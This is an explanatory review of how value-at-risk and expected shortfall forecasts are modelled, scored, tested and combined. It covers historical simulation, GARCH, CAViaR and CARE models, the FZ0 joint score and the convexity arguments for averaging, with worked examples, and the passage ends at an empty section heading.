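# Combining forecasts of value-at-risk and expected shortfall: simple averages, medians and weighted combinations against single models

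## Value-at-risk, expected shortfall and the models that forecast them

Value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) are the two standard measures of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period, usually one trading day. VaR is the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a small stated share of days, such as 2.5%. ES is the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds VaR. Banks use both to limit how much risk their traders take and to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses.

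Value-at-risk and expected shortfall (ES) can't be observed even afterwards, because a trading day produces only one profit or loss, which does not reveal the distribution behind it. Both measures therefore have to come from a statistical model. A risk manager can pick one of the many available, or combine several by averaging their forecasts, taking the median, or giving more weight to the models with better records. Forecasters have combined forecasts of the mean since the 1960s, and Taylor (2020), in *Forecast Combinations for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall*, notes that the simple average usually does very well there. Work on combining forecasts of tail risk came much later. Taylor knew of no earlier study that combined ES forecasts, presumably because statisticians had only recently found a way to score them.

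### Definitions

Write $L_t$ for the loss on day $t$, which is the day's return with its sign reversed, and $\alpha$ for the probability level. Given everything known at the close of the previous day,

$$P(L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t) = \alpha, \qquad \mathrm{ES}_t = E\,[\,L_t \mid L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t\,].$$

An exceedance is a day when the loss is larger than the VaR forecast. At the 2.5% level, a sound forecast should have about six exceedances in a year of 250 trading days. The spacing is the gap between a method's ES and VaR forecasts.

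Sign conventions differ. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (Taylor and Wang, 2025) works with returns, so its VaR and ES are negative numbers. The lecture text *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) puts a minus sign in front of the return quantile, which makes VaR a positive loss. All forecasts below are given as positive losses, which are easier to read, so a larger forecast means a more severe loss.

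Suppose the loss follows a standard normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation one. The point with 2.5% of the distribution above it is 1.96, so the VaR is 1.96. The ES is the average of everything beyond that point. For a normal density $\varphi$, the integral of $x\varphi(x)$ from $q$ upwards equals $\varphi(q)$, so

$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\varphi(1.96)}{0.025} = \frac{0.0584}{0.025} \approx 2.34.$$

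A portfolio of £1 million whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% would then have a VaR of £19,600 and an ES of about £23,400.

Real returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution. In the six stock indices that Taylor and Wang study, the kurtosis of daily returns (a measure of how heavy the tails are) runs from 9 to 14, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Two models can give almost the same VaR while the one with fatter tails gives a good deal higher ES. For example, a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed choice, can be rescaled to a standard deviation of one. Its 2.5% VaR is then 1.96, the same as under the normal, but its ES is 2.82, a fifth higher.

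### Methods that start from past losses or from volatility

The pool is the set of individual methods whose forecasts are combined. Taylor and Wang built a pool of 90 methods, almost all from a few families.

Historical simulation is the simplest. It rests on the assumption that tomorrow's loss is one more draw from the losses of the last $W$ days. Order those losses from the largest, $\ell_{(1)}$, downwards. *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* (2026) gives the ES as

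$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell_{(j)} + \delta\,\ell_{(k+1)}}{W\alpha},$$

where $k$ is the whole-number part of $W\alpha$ and $\delta$ is the remainder. With 250 days and a 2.5% level, $W\alpha$ is 6.25. The VaR is the seventh-largest loss of the past year, and the ES is the sum of the six largest plus a quarter of the seventh, divided by 6.25. So the whole forecast hangs on seven days.

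Each day in the window also carries the same weight until it drops out. When markets become volatile, the forecast barely moves for some time, and losses exceed it repeatedly. After markets calm down, it stays too high until the bad days leave the window. In Taylor's study of five stock indices, a standard test for predictable exceedances rejected historical simulation on every index, at both the 1% and the 5% level.

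The other simple approach is to forecast tomorrow's volatility and multiply it by a fixed number. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) updates the variance $\sigma^2$ each day with the latest squared return:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = 0.94\,\sigma^2_t + 0.06\,r^2_t.$$

The influence of any one day on an EWMA forecast halves about every 11 trading days, so the forecast responds quickly to changes in volatility. Under normal shocks, the 2.5% VaR is $1.96\,\sigma$ and the ES is $2.34\,\sigma$. If returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, these forecasts are likely to be too low at extreme levels, more so for ES than for VaR.

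GARCH models (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) add a constant, which pulls the variance back towards a long-run level after a shock:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + a\,r^2_t + b\,\sigma^2_t.$$

The GJR-GARCH model, named after Glosten, Jagannathan and Runkle, adds a term that applies only when the return is negative, because a fall in prices often raises volatility more than a rise of the same size. Forecasters must also choose a distribution for the shocks. Normal shocks tend to understate the tail. Student-t shocks allow for fat tails, but the degrees of freedom, which determine how fat the tails are, must be estimated from the data, and the estimate can be wrong. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) applied six common methods to US financial shares and sometimes estimated degrees of freedom barely above two, which made the VaR extremely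 high. Across those shares, the average 1% VaR on a $100 holding was $4.65 with EWMA and $7.70 with Student-t GARCH.

Filtered historical simulation avoids choosing a shape for the distribution. It divides each past return by the volatility that the model gave for that day and takes the quantile from these standardised values. A variant fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest of them. Both methods keep GARCH's quick response to changes in volatility and estimate the tail from the data, but they still depend on the volatility equation being about right.

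### Methods that model the tail itself

CAViaR (conditional autoregressive value-at-risk), which Engle and Manganelli introduced in 2004, leaves out the volatility step and gives the VaR an equation of its own. In the asymmetric-slope form, with positive losses,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \max(r_t, 0) + \beta_2 \max(-r_t, 0) + \beta_3\,\mathrm{VaR}_t.$$

The asymmetric model has separate coefficients for gains and losses, so a bad day can raise the forecast more than a good one. Two other variants treat gains and losses alike. The symmetric absolute value model uses the size of the return, and the indirect GARCH model follows the GARCH recursion. The separate coefficients seem to help. When *Modeling and Forecasting Tail Risk Spillovers* (2026) compared the variants over 470 daily forecasts, a statistical test rejected both symmetric models for most assets, while the asymmetric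 one sometimes passed.

Models that forecast a quantile directly don't need a distribution of returns, only an assumption about how the tail moves from day to day. Their drawback is that they have little data to learn from. In 1,800 days there should be about 45 exceedances of a 2.5% VaR, and these provide most of the information on how the tail behaves. Taylor (2020) reduced the problem by fitting the equation to the 7.5% quantile, where there are more observations, and using an extreme-value distribution to extend it further into the tail.

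CAViaR also needs a second equation to forecast ES. This equation can make ES a constant multiple of VaR, or it can give the gap between them its own dynamics, so that ES can grow relative to VaR in bad times.

CARE (conditional autoregressive expectile) models reach both measures through a less familiar quantity. The mean is the number that minimises the average squared error. An expectile does the same with unequal weights: here the squared errors get weight $1-\tau$ for losses above it and $\tau$ for losses below, with $\tau$ very small, which pushes it far into the tail. The model lets the expectile move over time through a CAViaR-type equation. The forecaster then searches for the $\tau$ at which the right share of past losses, say 2.5%, lies beyond the expectile, and uses that expectile as the VaR. If the mean return is zero, the ES follows directly:

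$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathrm{VaR}\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{(1-2\tau)\,\alpha}\right).$$

For the standard normal at 2.5%, the right $\tau$ is about 0.0048 and the bracket is 1.193. Multiplying this by the VaR of 1.96 gives 2.34, which matches the ES found above. A fixed $\tau$ also fixes the ratio of ES to VaR. Because the method squares its errors, a few very large losses can change the estimates substantially.

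Any of these equations can use a better measure of the day's volatility than the closing return. If an index falls 3% by noon and recovers by the close, its return is near zero, and a model that uses only closing prices would miss the swing. The daily range, which is the difference between the logs of the highest and lowest price, captures it. So does realised variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals (five minutes in Taylor and Wang's data), whose square root is the realised volatility. Taylor's HAR-Range (heterogeneous autoregressive) method predicts tomorrow's range from the range of the past day, week and month, and converts the prediction into a variance with Student-t shocks. Intraday prices cost money and need cleaning, whereas daily highs and lows are easy to get. Neither measure includes the price change between one day's close and the next day's opening if it is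 calculated from trading hours alone.

Of the 90 methods in Taylor and Wang's pool, 54 are GARCH or GJR-GARCH variants, 18 are CAViaR models, 9 are CARE models and 9 are simple ones such as historical simulation and EWMA. An equal-weighted average of that pool is therefore mostly an average of GARCH forecasts, many of them from closely related models.

### How far the forecasts differ

Taylor and Wang describe the variety among the methods' forecasts over 3,600 days of the FTSE 100 as "quite substantial". As an example, they plot the 90 pairs of value-at-risk and expected shortfall forecasts made at the close of 18 May 2022 for the following day. The pairs are widely scattered, and their centre depends on how it is defined. The average pair, the median pair and the "deepest" pair, meaning the one most surrounded by the others, are all different. The deepest pair that day came from a CARE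 model that used the daily range.

Danielsson and colleagues measured the spread for a much smaller pool of six methods. For each day, they divided the highest 1% VaR forecast by the lowest. For the S&P 500, this ratio averaged 1.76 between 1974 and 2012. It peaked at 6.74 in the 2007–09 recession and at 9.52 around the crash of October 1987. The ratio depends only on the two extreme methods, so a single failed estimate can inflate it, and the peaks may overstate how much the methods disagreed overall. But the pattern of near-agreement in calm markets and wide gaps in turbulent ones is plausible, because the methods respond to shocks at very different speeds.

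Banks' own systems also differ, though less. The European Banking Authority (EBA) asks banks to compute the VaR of identical hypothetical portfolios, and its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) cover 43 banks. The EBA measures dispersion as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum, which averaged 14%. At that level, the upper-quartile VaR is about a third higher than the lower-quartile VaR for the same positions. Dispersion was smaller but still present among banks that use only historical simulation, so choices of data and detail matter as well as the choice of model family.

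### Rolling windows and out-of-sample forecasts

A model that fits the past well may still forecast badly, so the studies judge methods on days not used to fit them. They usually use a rolling window. Taylor and Wang have 5,400 daily observations for each index. They fit every method to days 1 to 1,800 and forecast day 1,801, then move the window forward one day and repeat to the end of the data. This yields 3,600 out-of-sample forecasts per method.

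Weighted combinations need past forecasts to estimate their weights, which requires a second stretch of data. The first 1,800 forecasts are used to set the weights, which are also updated daily, and only the last 1,800 days count in the comparison. Taylor's earlier study has the same structure, with 6,000 observations and 2,000-day windows.

Even a long evaluation period contains few exceedances, the events that matter most. A period of 1,800 days should contain only about 45 at the 2.5% level, and 2,000 days only about 20 at the 1% level. With so few, small differences between good methods are hard to tell from luck. The length of the estimation window is a compromise, because a long window gives steadier estimates but a short one drops outdated market conditions sooner. Taylor and Wang found that every combining method was more accurate with 900-day windows than with 1,800-day windows.

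### Three meanings of "the best single model"

Claims that averaging beats the best model can mean different things. The most demanding comparison is with the model that scores best over the whole evaluation period. Nobody could have identified that model in advance, and with many candidates and few exceedances, part of its lead is likely to be luck. The least demanding comparison is with the average performance of the models in the pool, which is roughly what a bank gets if it adopts a respectable method without testing the alternatives.

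The figures below are Taylor's results at the 1% level. Each is the percentage by which a joint score for VaR and ES improves on historical simulation, so higher is better. The pool is his four more sophisticated methods: GJR-GARCH, HAR-Range, CARE and CAViaR. The "typical" column is the mean of the four methods' results.

| Index | Typical method | Best method in hindsight | Simple average of the forecasts |
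|---|---|---|---|
| CAC 40 | 7.6 | 9.0 (HAR-Range) | 8.3 |
| DAX 30 | 7.8 | 9.6 (HAR-Range) | 9.1 |
| FTSE 100 | 8.8 | 8.9 (HAR-Range and CARE) | 9.5 |
| Nikkei 225 | 12.3 | 13.2 (CARE) | 14.1 |
| S&P 500 | 9.9 | 10.8 (HAR-Range) | 10.5 |

The simple average beats the typical method on all five indices. It beats the best method in hindsight on two and loses to it on three, so whether averaging looks better depends on the benchmark.

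They also show why the method that did best in hindsight is a poor guide to which one to use. HAR-Range ranked first or joint first on four of the indices but last of the four methods on the Nikkei. *Combining Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall forecasts via the Model Confidence Set* (Amendola, Candila and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 methods on nine indices and found none that passed every test on all of them.

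A combination can also be compared with the single model that looked best at the time. Taylor and Wang call this dynamic selection. Each day, it uses only the forecast from the method with the lowest joint score over the most recent window. A risk manager could follow this rule in real time, which makes it the fair benchmark for any combination. It does well when one method stays ahead for years but badly when the best method changes, because it switches only after the previous one has produced a run of poor forecasts.

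## How tail-risk forecasts are scored and tested

Dynamic selection picks the method with the lowest recent score, and any claim that one tail-risk forecast beats another also depends on a score. A score compares each forecast with the day's actual profit or loss and averages the result over many days. A score is useful only if the true VaR and ES would get the best average, and many formulas that look reasonable fail this condition.

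Gneiting (2009) showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a badly chosen scoring formula can rank a poor forecaster first. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and compared three forecasters: a "statistician" who knew the process and forecast the true mean each day, an "optimist" who always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" who always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist came first narrowly on average absolute error and by a wide margin on percentage error. The optimist came first when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast instead of by the actual value.

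Forecasting the mean gives the lowest squared error on average, while forecasting the median gives the lowest absolute error. In this simulation the median of each day's distribution was less than half its mean, so very low forecasts scored best on absolute error. A score is strictly consistent for a quantity if only the true value of that quantity has the lowest expected score. A quantity that has such a score is called elicitable.

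### The quantile score

VaR is elicitable. Its usual score is the quantile score, which for a VaR forecast $q$ and a loss $L$ is

$$\mathrm{QS} = (\mathbf{1}\{L>q\}-\alpha)(L-q).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{L>q\}$ equals one when the loss exceeds the VaR forecast and zero otherwise. Suppose the VaR forecast is 2% at the 2.5% level. If the loss is 0.5%, the score is 0.025 × 1.5 = 0.0375. If the loss is 3%, it is 0.975 × 1 = 0.975. Each percentage point by which the loss exceeds the VaR therefore adds 39 times as much to the score as each percentage point by which it falls short.

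This imbalance makes the true VaR the best forecast. Raising $q$ slightly increases the score at rate $\alpha$ on days without an exceedance and reduces it at rate $1-\alpha$ on exceedance days. The expected score therefore changes at rate $\alpha - P(L>q)$, which is zero when the probability of an exceedance is exactly $\alpha$. The expected score improves as $q$ rises to that point and worsens beyond it. The score is also convex in the forecast, which matters for averaging.

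Gneiting describes a family of consistent scores for VaR that replace $L$ and $q$ in the last bracket of the quantile score with $g(L)$ and $g(q)$, for any increasing function $g$. Every score with a strictly increasing $g$ ranks the true VaR first, but two of these scores can rank two wrong forecasts differently.

### Scoring VaR and ES together

No score is consistent for ES alone. Gneiting, who called ES conditional value-at-risk, proved this and suggested that it might explain why so few researchers had evaluated ES forecasts.

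Two portfolios show why expected shortfall (ES) is difficult to score. ES here is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Portfolio A loses exactly 2 every day, so its ES is 2. Portfolio B loses 4 with probability 1.25% and nothing otherwise. Half of its worst 2.5% of outcomes are losses of 4 and half are zero, so its ES is also 2. If ES had a strictly consistent score, a forecast of 2 would have the lowest expected score for both portfolios.

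Now suppose a coin toss decides each day which portfolio to hold. The expected score of any forecast is then the average of its expected scores for A and B, so 2 would still be the best forecast. But the expected shortfall is now 2.5, because the worst 2.5% of outcomes consist of losses of 4 with probability 0.625% and losses of 2 with probability 1.875%. The supposed score favours the wrong forecast, so no such score can exist.

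Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, showed that ES, which has no score of its own, can be scored together with VaR. Statisticians already knew that the variance, which also lacks its own score, can be scored together with the mean, because the two can be calculated from the averages of the return and of its square. Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that only pairs of this kind could be scored together. Fissler and Ziegel disproved this and found the general form that, under mild conditions, every joint score for VaR and ES takes. One part scores VaR alone and can be zero, and the other links VaR and ES.

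The most widely used member of this class is FZ0, which leaves out the VaR-only part. For a VaR forecast $q$ and an ES forecast $e$, both positive, it is

$$\mathrm{FZ0} = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{L>q\}(L-q)}{\alpha e} + \frac{q}{e} + \log e - 1.$$

For a fixed $e$, the terms that contain $q$ amount to the quantile score divided by $\alpha e$, so the best $q$ is the true VaR whatever the ES forecast. At the true VaR, the expected value of $q + \mathbf{1}\{L>q\}(L-q)/\alpha$ is the true ES, $e^*$. The expected score is then $e^*/e + \log e - 1$, which is lowest at $e = e^*$, where it equals $\log e^*$.

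Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, also use FZ0 to build models, choosing the parameters that give the lowest average FZ0 on past data. This method requires almost no assumptions about the distribution of returns.

The table below gives the FZ0 of two forecasts at the 2.5% level, with returns in per cent. The first is the standard normal forecast worked out earlier, and the second is more cautious.

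| Forecast | Quiet day, loss of 0.5 | Exceedance day, loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR 1.96, ES 2.34 | 0.69 | 18.47 |
| VaR 2.50, ES 3.00 | 0.93 | 7.60 |

On the quiet day the first term of FZ0 is zero, so the normal forecast scores 1.96/2.34 + log 2.34 − 1 = 0.69, as it would for any other loss below the VaR. On the exceedance day the first term adds (3 − 1.96)/(0.025 × 2.34) = 17.78. The cautious forecast scores 0.24 worse on each quiet day but 10.87 better on the exceedance day, so one such loss makes up for about 45 quiet days. At this level there should be 39 quiet days for every exceedance, so the ranking of these two forecasts over a year or two would depend on the size of a few losses.

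Taylor uses the asymmetric Laplace (AL) score, named after a probability distribution whose negative log-likelihood takes this form when the mean return is zero. It differs from FZ0 only by a constant:

$$\mathrm{AL} = \mathrm{FZ0} + 1 - \log(1-\alpha).$$

At the 2.5% level the constant is 1.025 for every forecast, so the two scores rank forecasts identically and give the same differences between forecasts.

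A consistent score is guaranteed to rank a forecast first only if the forecast is exactly right, and no real model's forecasts are. Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann (2019), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall*, note that the ranking of imperfect forecasts can change with the choice of score. Taylor checked for this using three more joint scores and the quantile score, and the results were reasonably consistent across scores.

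### Percentage skill scores and their limits

Taylor's percentages in the previous section are skill scores, calculated from the AL score with historical simulation as the benchmark. Many studies report results in this form.

Skill scores based on the quantile score don't depend on the units of returns. Measuring returns in per cent instead of decimals multiplies every quantile score by 100, so the ratio between two methods stays the same. FZ0 and AL contain $\log e$, so the same change adds log 100, or 4.61, to every score. That changes the ratio between two methods, and therefore the skill score, but not the difference between them.

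The average scores in *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* show how large the effect can be. Over 3,772 days of a stock-bond portfolio, with returns in decimals, historical simulation averaged an FZ0 score of −3.972 and Student-t GARCH averaged −4.183. The next table expresses this comparison in three ways.

| Score and units | Historical simulation | Student-t GARCH | Skill score (%) |
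|---|---|---|---|
| FZ0, returns in decimals | −3.972 | −4.183 | 5.3 |
| AL, returns in decimals | −2.947 | −3.158 | 7.2 |
| FZ0, returns in per cent | 0.633 | 0.422 | 33.3 |

The difference between the two methods is 0.211 in every row. The percentage improvement also depends on the benchmark. EWMA had an average FZ0 of −4.109 on the same days, and the GARCH forecasts improve on it by only 1.8% with returns in decimals.

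Taylor had a similar problem with another joint score, under which the methods' averages agreed to three significant figures, so he added log 2 to the score to make the differences visible. GJR-GARCH then improved on historical simulation by 20.0% at the 1% level, compared with 8.7% under the AL score and 33.0% under a different joint score. Skill scores can therefore rank methods within a study that uses a single score and benchmark, but they can't be compared across papers. A 10% gain in one paper may reflect a smaller improvement than a 5% gain in another.

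### Calibration tests

Calibration tests check whether exceedances occur as the forecasts imply. Unlike a score comparison, they look at one method at a time.

Kupiec's 1995 test compares the number of exceedances with the expected number. For a 1% VaR over 2,000 days, the expected number is 20, and the test accepts any count from 12 to 29 at the usual 5% significance level. A model whose VaR is so low that losses exceed it on 1.3% of days would have 26 exceedances on average and would pass about three times in four.

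Useless forecasts can also produce the right number of exceedances. A forecaster could announce an enormous VaR on 19 days out of 20 and a VaR of zero on the remaining day, chosen at random. Losses are above zero about half the time, so exceedances would occur on about 2.5% of days, as a 2.5% VaR requires.

Christoffersen's 1998 test also checks whether exceedances are independent by comparing how often they follow other exceedances with how often they follow days without one. Models that react slowly to volatility tend to fail because their exceedances cluster. At extreme levels, though, the test has few exceedances to compare. If 20 independent exceedances occurred in 2,000 days, at least two would fall on consecutive days in only about one sample in five. A forecaster who picks exceedance days at random would pass, since the exceedances are independent.

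Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test would reject that forecaster's VaR forecasts. It subtracts $\alpha$ from the exceedance indicator and regresses the result on a constant, its values over the previous four days and the current VaR forecast. All the coefficients should be zero, because nothing known the day before should help to predict an exceedance. But this forecaster's VaR forecast predicts exceedances very well, since they occur only when it is zero.

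For ES, Taylor used a bootstrap test from McNeil and Frey (2000). On each exceedance day, the test subtracts the ES forecast from the loss and divides the result by the VaR forecast. These values should average zero, and resampling them repeatedly shows how far the average could differ from zero by chance. Bayer and Dimitriadis proposed regression tests that use the joint score to fit the ES as a straight-line function of its forecast. The intercept should be zero and the slope one. One version also needs the VaR forecasts, but another needs only the ES forecasts.

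Passing these tests does not show that one forecast is more accurate than another. Always forecasting the long-run 2.5% quantile gives about the right number of exceedances over many years, even though it understates risk in turbulent markets and overstates it in calm ones. Exceedances are also so rare that a test may fail to detect a faulty forecast.

Historical simulation can have a nearly correct exceedance rate and still score poorly. On the stock-bond portfolio in *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?*, its exceedance rate was 2.49%, the closest of the twelve methods to 2.5%, but its average FZ0 loss was the worst. The dynamic quantile test rejected it, so a wider set of tests would have revealed the weakness.

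Even a wider set of tests, used alone, can lead a risk manager to drop a competitive method. At the 1% level, Taylor's CARE and CAViaR methods passed the count, dynamic quantile and ES tests on all five indices. HAR-Range failed the count test on two indices and the dynamic quantile test on two, yet it had the best average AL skill score of the single methods, at 9.8% against 9.5% for CARE and 9.0% for CAViaR. Gaps this small may be due to chance, but HAR-Range was at least competitive.

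Failures should also be interpreted carefully when a study runs many tests. In the stock-bond study, which covered four portfolios and three window lengths, one method failed six of 24 ES regression tests at the 5% significance level, but none of the six failures remained significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Studies of the 2008–09 crisis also score forecasts by the capital charge.

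### Testing differences in scores

The Diebold-Mariano test compares two methods by the average daily difference between their scores. It divides this average by its standard error, which is usually adjusted for correlation between nearby days. A result beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level.

FZ0 suits this test because the difference between two methods' FZ0 scores stays the same if losses and forecasts all double, whereas the difference between their quantile scores doubles. A volatile period therefore doesn't dominate an FZ0 comparison just because its losses and forecasts are larger. Amendola and colleagues cite evidence, mainly from volatility forecasting, that this property makes the test better at detecting real differences.

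A test that compares average scores doesn't easily detect differences between forecasters. Suppose daily losses are normal, one forecaster knows the volatility and another overstates it by 10% every day. At the 1% level, the gap between their expected FZ0 scores is 0.025. Over 2,000 days the standard error of the average gap is about 0.017, so the test would find a significant difference only about three times in ten. Fat tails would probably make the difference harder to detect.

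To compare many methods, researchers often use the model confidence set of Hansen, Lunde and Nason. The procedure starts with every method and tests whether they could all have the same expected score. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst method and tests again. It stops when the test no longer rejects, and the remaining set contains the best method with a chosen level of confidence, often 75% or 90%.

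Inclusion in the set is weak evidence in a method's favour, since the set can be large just because the data are uninformative. Taylor ran the procedure 100 times, once for each combination of five indices, five scores, two probability levels and two confidence levels. Historical simulation was never in the set, while the other four single methods were in it most of the time. The procedure could therefore identify a poor method but seldom distinguish between the good ones.

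### Encompassing tests

Two methods can have equal scores and still use different information, in which case a combination might beat both. Encompassing tests look for this. They combine two forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ as

$$\theta_0 + \theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2$$

and find the coefficients that give the lowest average score. If the best weights are $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, then $f_2$ adds nothing and $f_1$ encompasses it.

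Giacomini and Komunjer built an encompassing test for VaR in 2005, using the quantile score. Researchers run it in both directions. If the test rejects only the claim that $f_1$ encompasses $f_2$, they choose $f_2$, and vice versa. If it rejects both claims, each forecast contains information the other lacks, which supports combining them. If it rejects neither, it gives no guidance. Fuertes and Olmo developed a related VaR test in 2013 and also combined VaR forecasts from daily and intraday models, which are natural candidates for combination because they use different data.

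Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann extended the idea to ES with three tests. The joint test covers VaR and ES together. The auxiliary test uses both forecasts but tests only the ES weights. They designed the strict test to need only ES forecasts because the Basel rules require banks to report ES but not the VaR behind it. It uses the ES forecasts in place of the missing VaR forecasts, which is exactly right when one is a fixed multiple of the other, as in a standard GARCH model.

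In simulations where one GARCH forecast encompassed the other, a sound test should wrongly reject encompassing in 10% of samples. With 2,500 days of returns, the strict test rejected it in about 11% of samples and Giacomini and Komunjer's VaR test in about 18%. The VaR test is less reliable because it requires an estimate of how densely losses cluster around the VaR, which is hard to make so far into the tail. On simulated returns from a model close to the one in Giacomini and Komunjer's experiments, all the tests were much worse at detecting that both forecasts were useful.

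Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann then applied the tests to IBM shares, the S&P 500 and the DAX 30 from June 2000 to May 2019, at the 2.5% level. They compared eight methods in pairs over 2,779 days. The methods included historical simulation, EWMA, GJR-GARCH and several models that forecast VaR and ES directly. The table shows their percentages as numbers of pairs, out of 28 for each asset, at the 10% significance level.

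| Asset | Strict ES test: one method preferred | Strict ES test: combine | Strict ES test: no verdict | VaR test: combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 19 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| S&P 500 | 19 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| DAX 30 | 25 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

In the ES tests, one method usually encompassed the other, meaning the other was unnecessary. Historical simulation never encompassed another method on any of the three assets. The VaR test supported combining far more often, but some of those results are probably due to its tendency to reject a true null hypothesis.

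Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann suggest that combining helped more with IBM because an index is already diversified and has fewer extreme returns. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single share. The methods' forecasts were also more alike for the indices, which makes the tests less likely to detect a benefit from combining. Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann estimated each model's parameters only once, on the first 2,000 days, so the forecasts for 2019 still used estimates from about mid-2008. Regular re-estimation might have changed the results.

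When the test rejects in both directions, it shows that some weighted combination beats both forecasts. But the test finds those weights using the same days it uses to evaluate the forecasts, whereas a risk manager must choose weights in advance. The result therefore doesn't show that a simple average, or a combination with weights estimated from past data, would beat the better of the two methods.

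## Why an average can beat each of its parts, and when it cannot

The quantile score is convex, so the average of several VaR forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average. This gives a risk manager a reason in advance to expect a gain from averaging, which an encompassing test can't provide. Averaging protects against picking a bad model, but the average can still score worse than the best one. The guarantee does not hold when VaR and ES are scored together.

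### The guarantee for VaR

For a given loss $L$, the quantile score is the larger of two straight lines in the forecast $q$:

$$\mathrm{QS}(q) = \max\{(1-\alpha)(L-q),\ \alpha(q-L)\}.$$

Take $M$ forecasts $q_1,\dots,q_M$ with average $\bar q$. On a straight line, the value at $\bar q$ is the average of the values at the individual forecasts. None of those values is above the forecast's score, because the score is the larger of the two lines. So both lines, at $\bar q$, lie at or below the average score, and therefore

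$$\mathrm{QS}(\bar q) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{QS}(q_i).$$

A function with this property is convex. The inequality holds every day and for any loss, so it also holds for the total over any period. It requires no assumption about how returns behave or how good the models are. Taylor and Wang compare a combination to an investment portfolio that diversifies the risk of choosing a poor forecast, and for VaR the inequality makes that comparison exact.

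Averaging two VaR forecasts lowers the score, relative to the mean of their scores, only on days when the loss falls between them. The gain on those days is half the distance from the loss to the nearer forecast. On other days the score is linear between the two forecasts, so the averaged forecast scores exactly the mean of their scores. For example, if the VaR forecasts are 1.8 and 2.2 and the loss is 2.1, they score 0.2925 and 0.0025 at the 2.5% level, a mean of 0.1475. The midpoint of 2.0 scores 0.0975. The gain of 0.05 is half the distance of 0.1 between the loss and the 2.2 forecast. A standard normal loss falls between 1.8 and 2.2 on about 2.2% of days, which is five or six trading days a year.

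Beating the better of two forecasts is harder. On any one day, the average can do this only if the forecasts lie on either side of the true VaR, so that their errors partly cancel. This is called bracketing. The expected quantile score falls as the forecast rises towards the true VaR and increases beyond it. If both forecasts are too low, their average is further from the true VaR than the higher forecast, so it has a worse (higher) expected score.

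### Why the guarantee fails for VaR and ES together

FZ0 is not convex in the pair of forecasts. On a quiet day, when the loss is below the VaR forecast, it reduces to $q/e + \log e - 1$. Its second derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial q^2}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial^2}{\partial q\,\partial e}=-\frac{1}{e^2},\qquad \frac{\partial^2}{\partial e^2}=\frac{2q-e}{e^3}.$$

The matrix of second derivatives of a convex function never has a negative determinant. Here the determinant is $-1/e^4$, which is negative for every forecast, so the score is not convex on quiet days. At the 2.5% level, about 39 days in 40 are quiet. The AL score has the same problem.

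The failure is easiest to see when two models have the same ratio of ES to VaR. The term $q/e$ is then the same for both, and on a quiet day their scores differ only through $\log e$. Because the logarithm is concave, the average forecast scores worse than the average of the two models' scores. With ES forecasts of 2 and 4, the average of the logs is 1.040 and the log of the average is 1.099, so averaging adds 0.059 to the score on each quiet day. The average forecast may make up this loss on exceedance days, when the lower forecast receives a heavy penalty, but this is not guaranteed.

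A weaker result survives. Proposition 1 in *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* concerns forecasts that share a fixed ratio of ES to VaR and differ only in their volatility $\sigma$, as those of two GARCH models with normal shocks do. Write the VaR as $c_q\sigma$ and the ES as $c_e\sigma$. The slope of the expected FZ0 score is

$$\frac{dS}{d\sigma} = \frac{\alpha c_e\sigma - E[L\,\mathbf{1}\{L>c_q\sigma\}]}{\alpha c_e\sigma^2}.$$

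The first term in the numerator grows with $\sigma$, while the second shrinks or stays level because a higher VaR leaves fewer exceedances. The numerator can therefore change sign only once, from negative to positive, so the expected score has a single minimum. Any forecast between two others on this line is therefore no worse in expectation than the worse of the two. The paper applies the result to mixtures of variances, but it also covers the simple average, which lies between the forecasts it combines.

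The conclusion doesn't actually depend on a common ratio. FZ0 can be written as $G(q)/e + \log e - 1$, where $G(q) = q + \max(L-q,0)/\alpha$ is convex in $q$. A pair of forecasts scores $c$ or better if

$$G(q) \le e\,(c+1-\log e).$$

The right-hand side is concave in $e$, so if two pairs satisfy the inequality, their average does too. If we set $c$ equal to the worse of the two scores, both pairs satisfy the inequality, so their average never scores worse than the worse pair on any given day. The same argument works for the expected score on that day, with the expected value of $G$ in place of $G$.

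### Two forecasters and one true volatility

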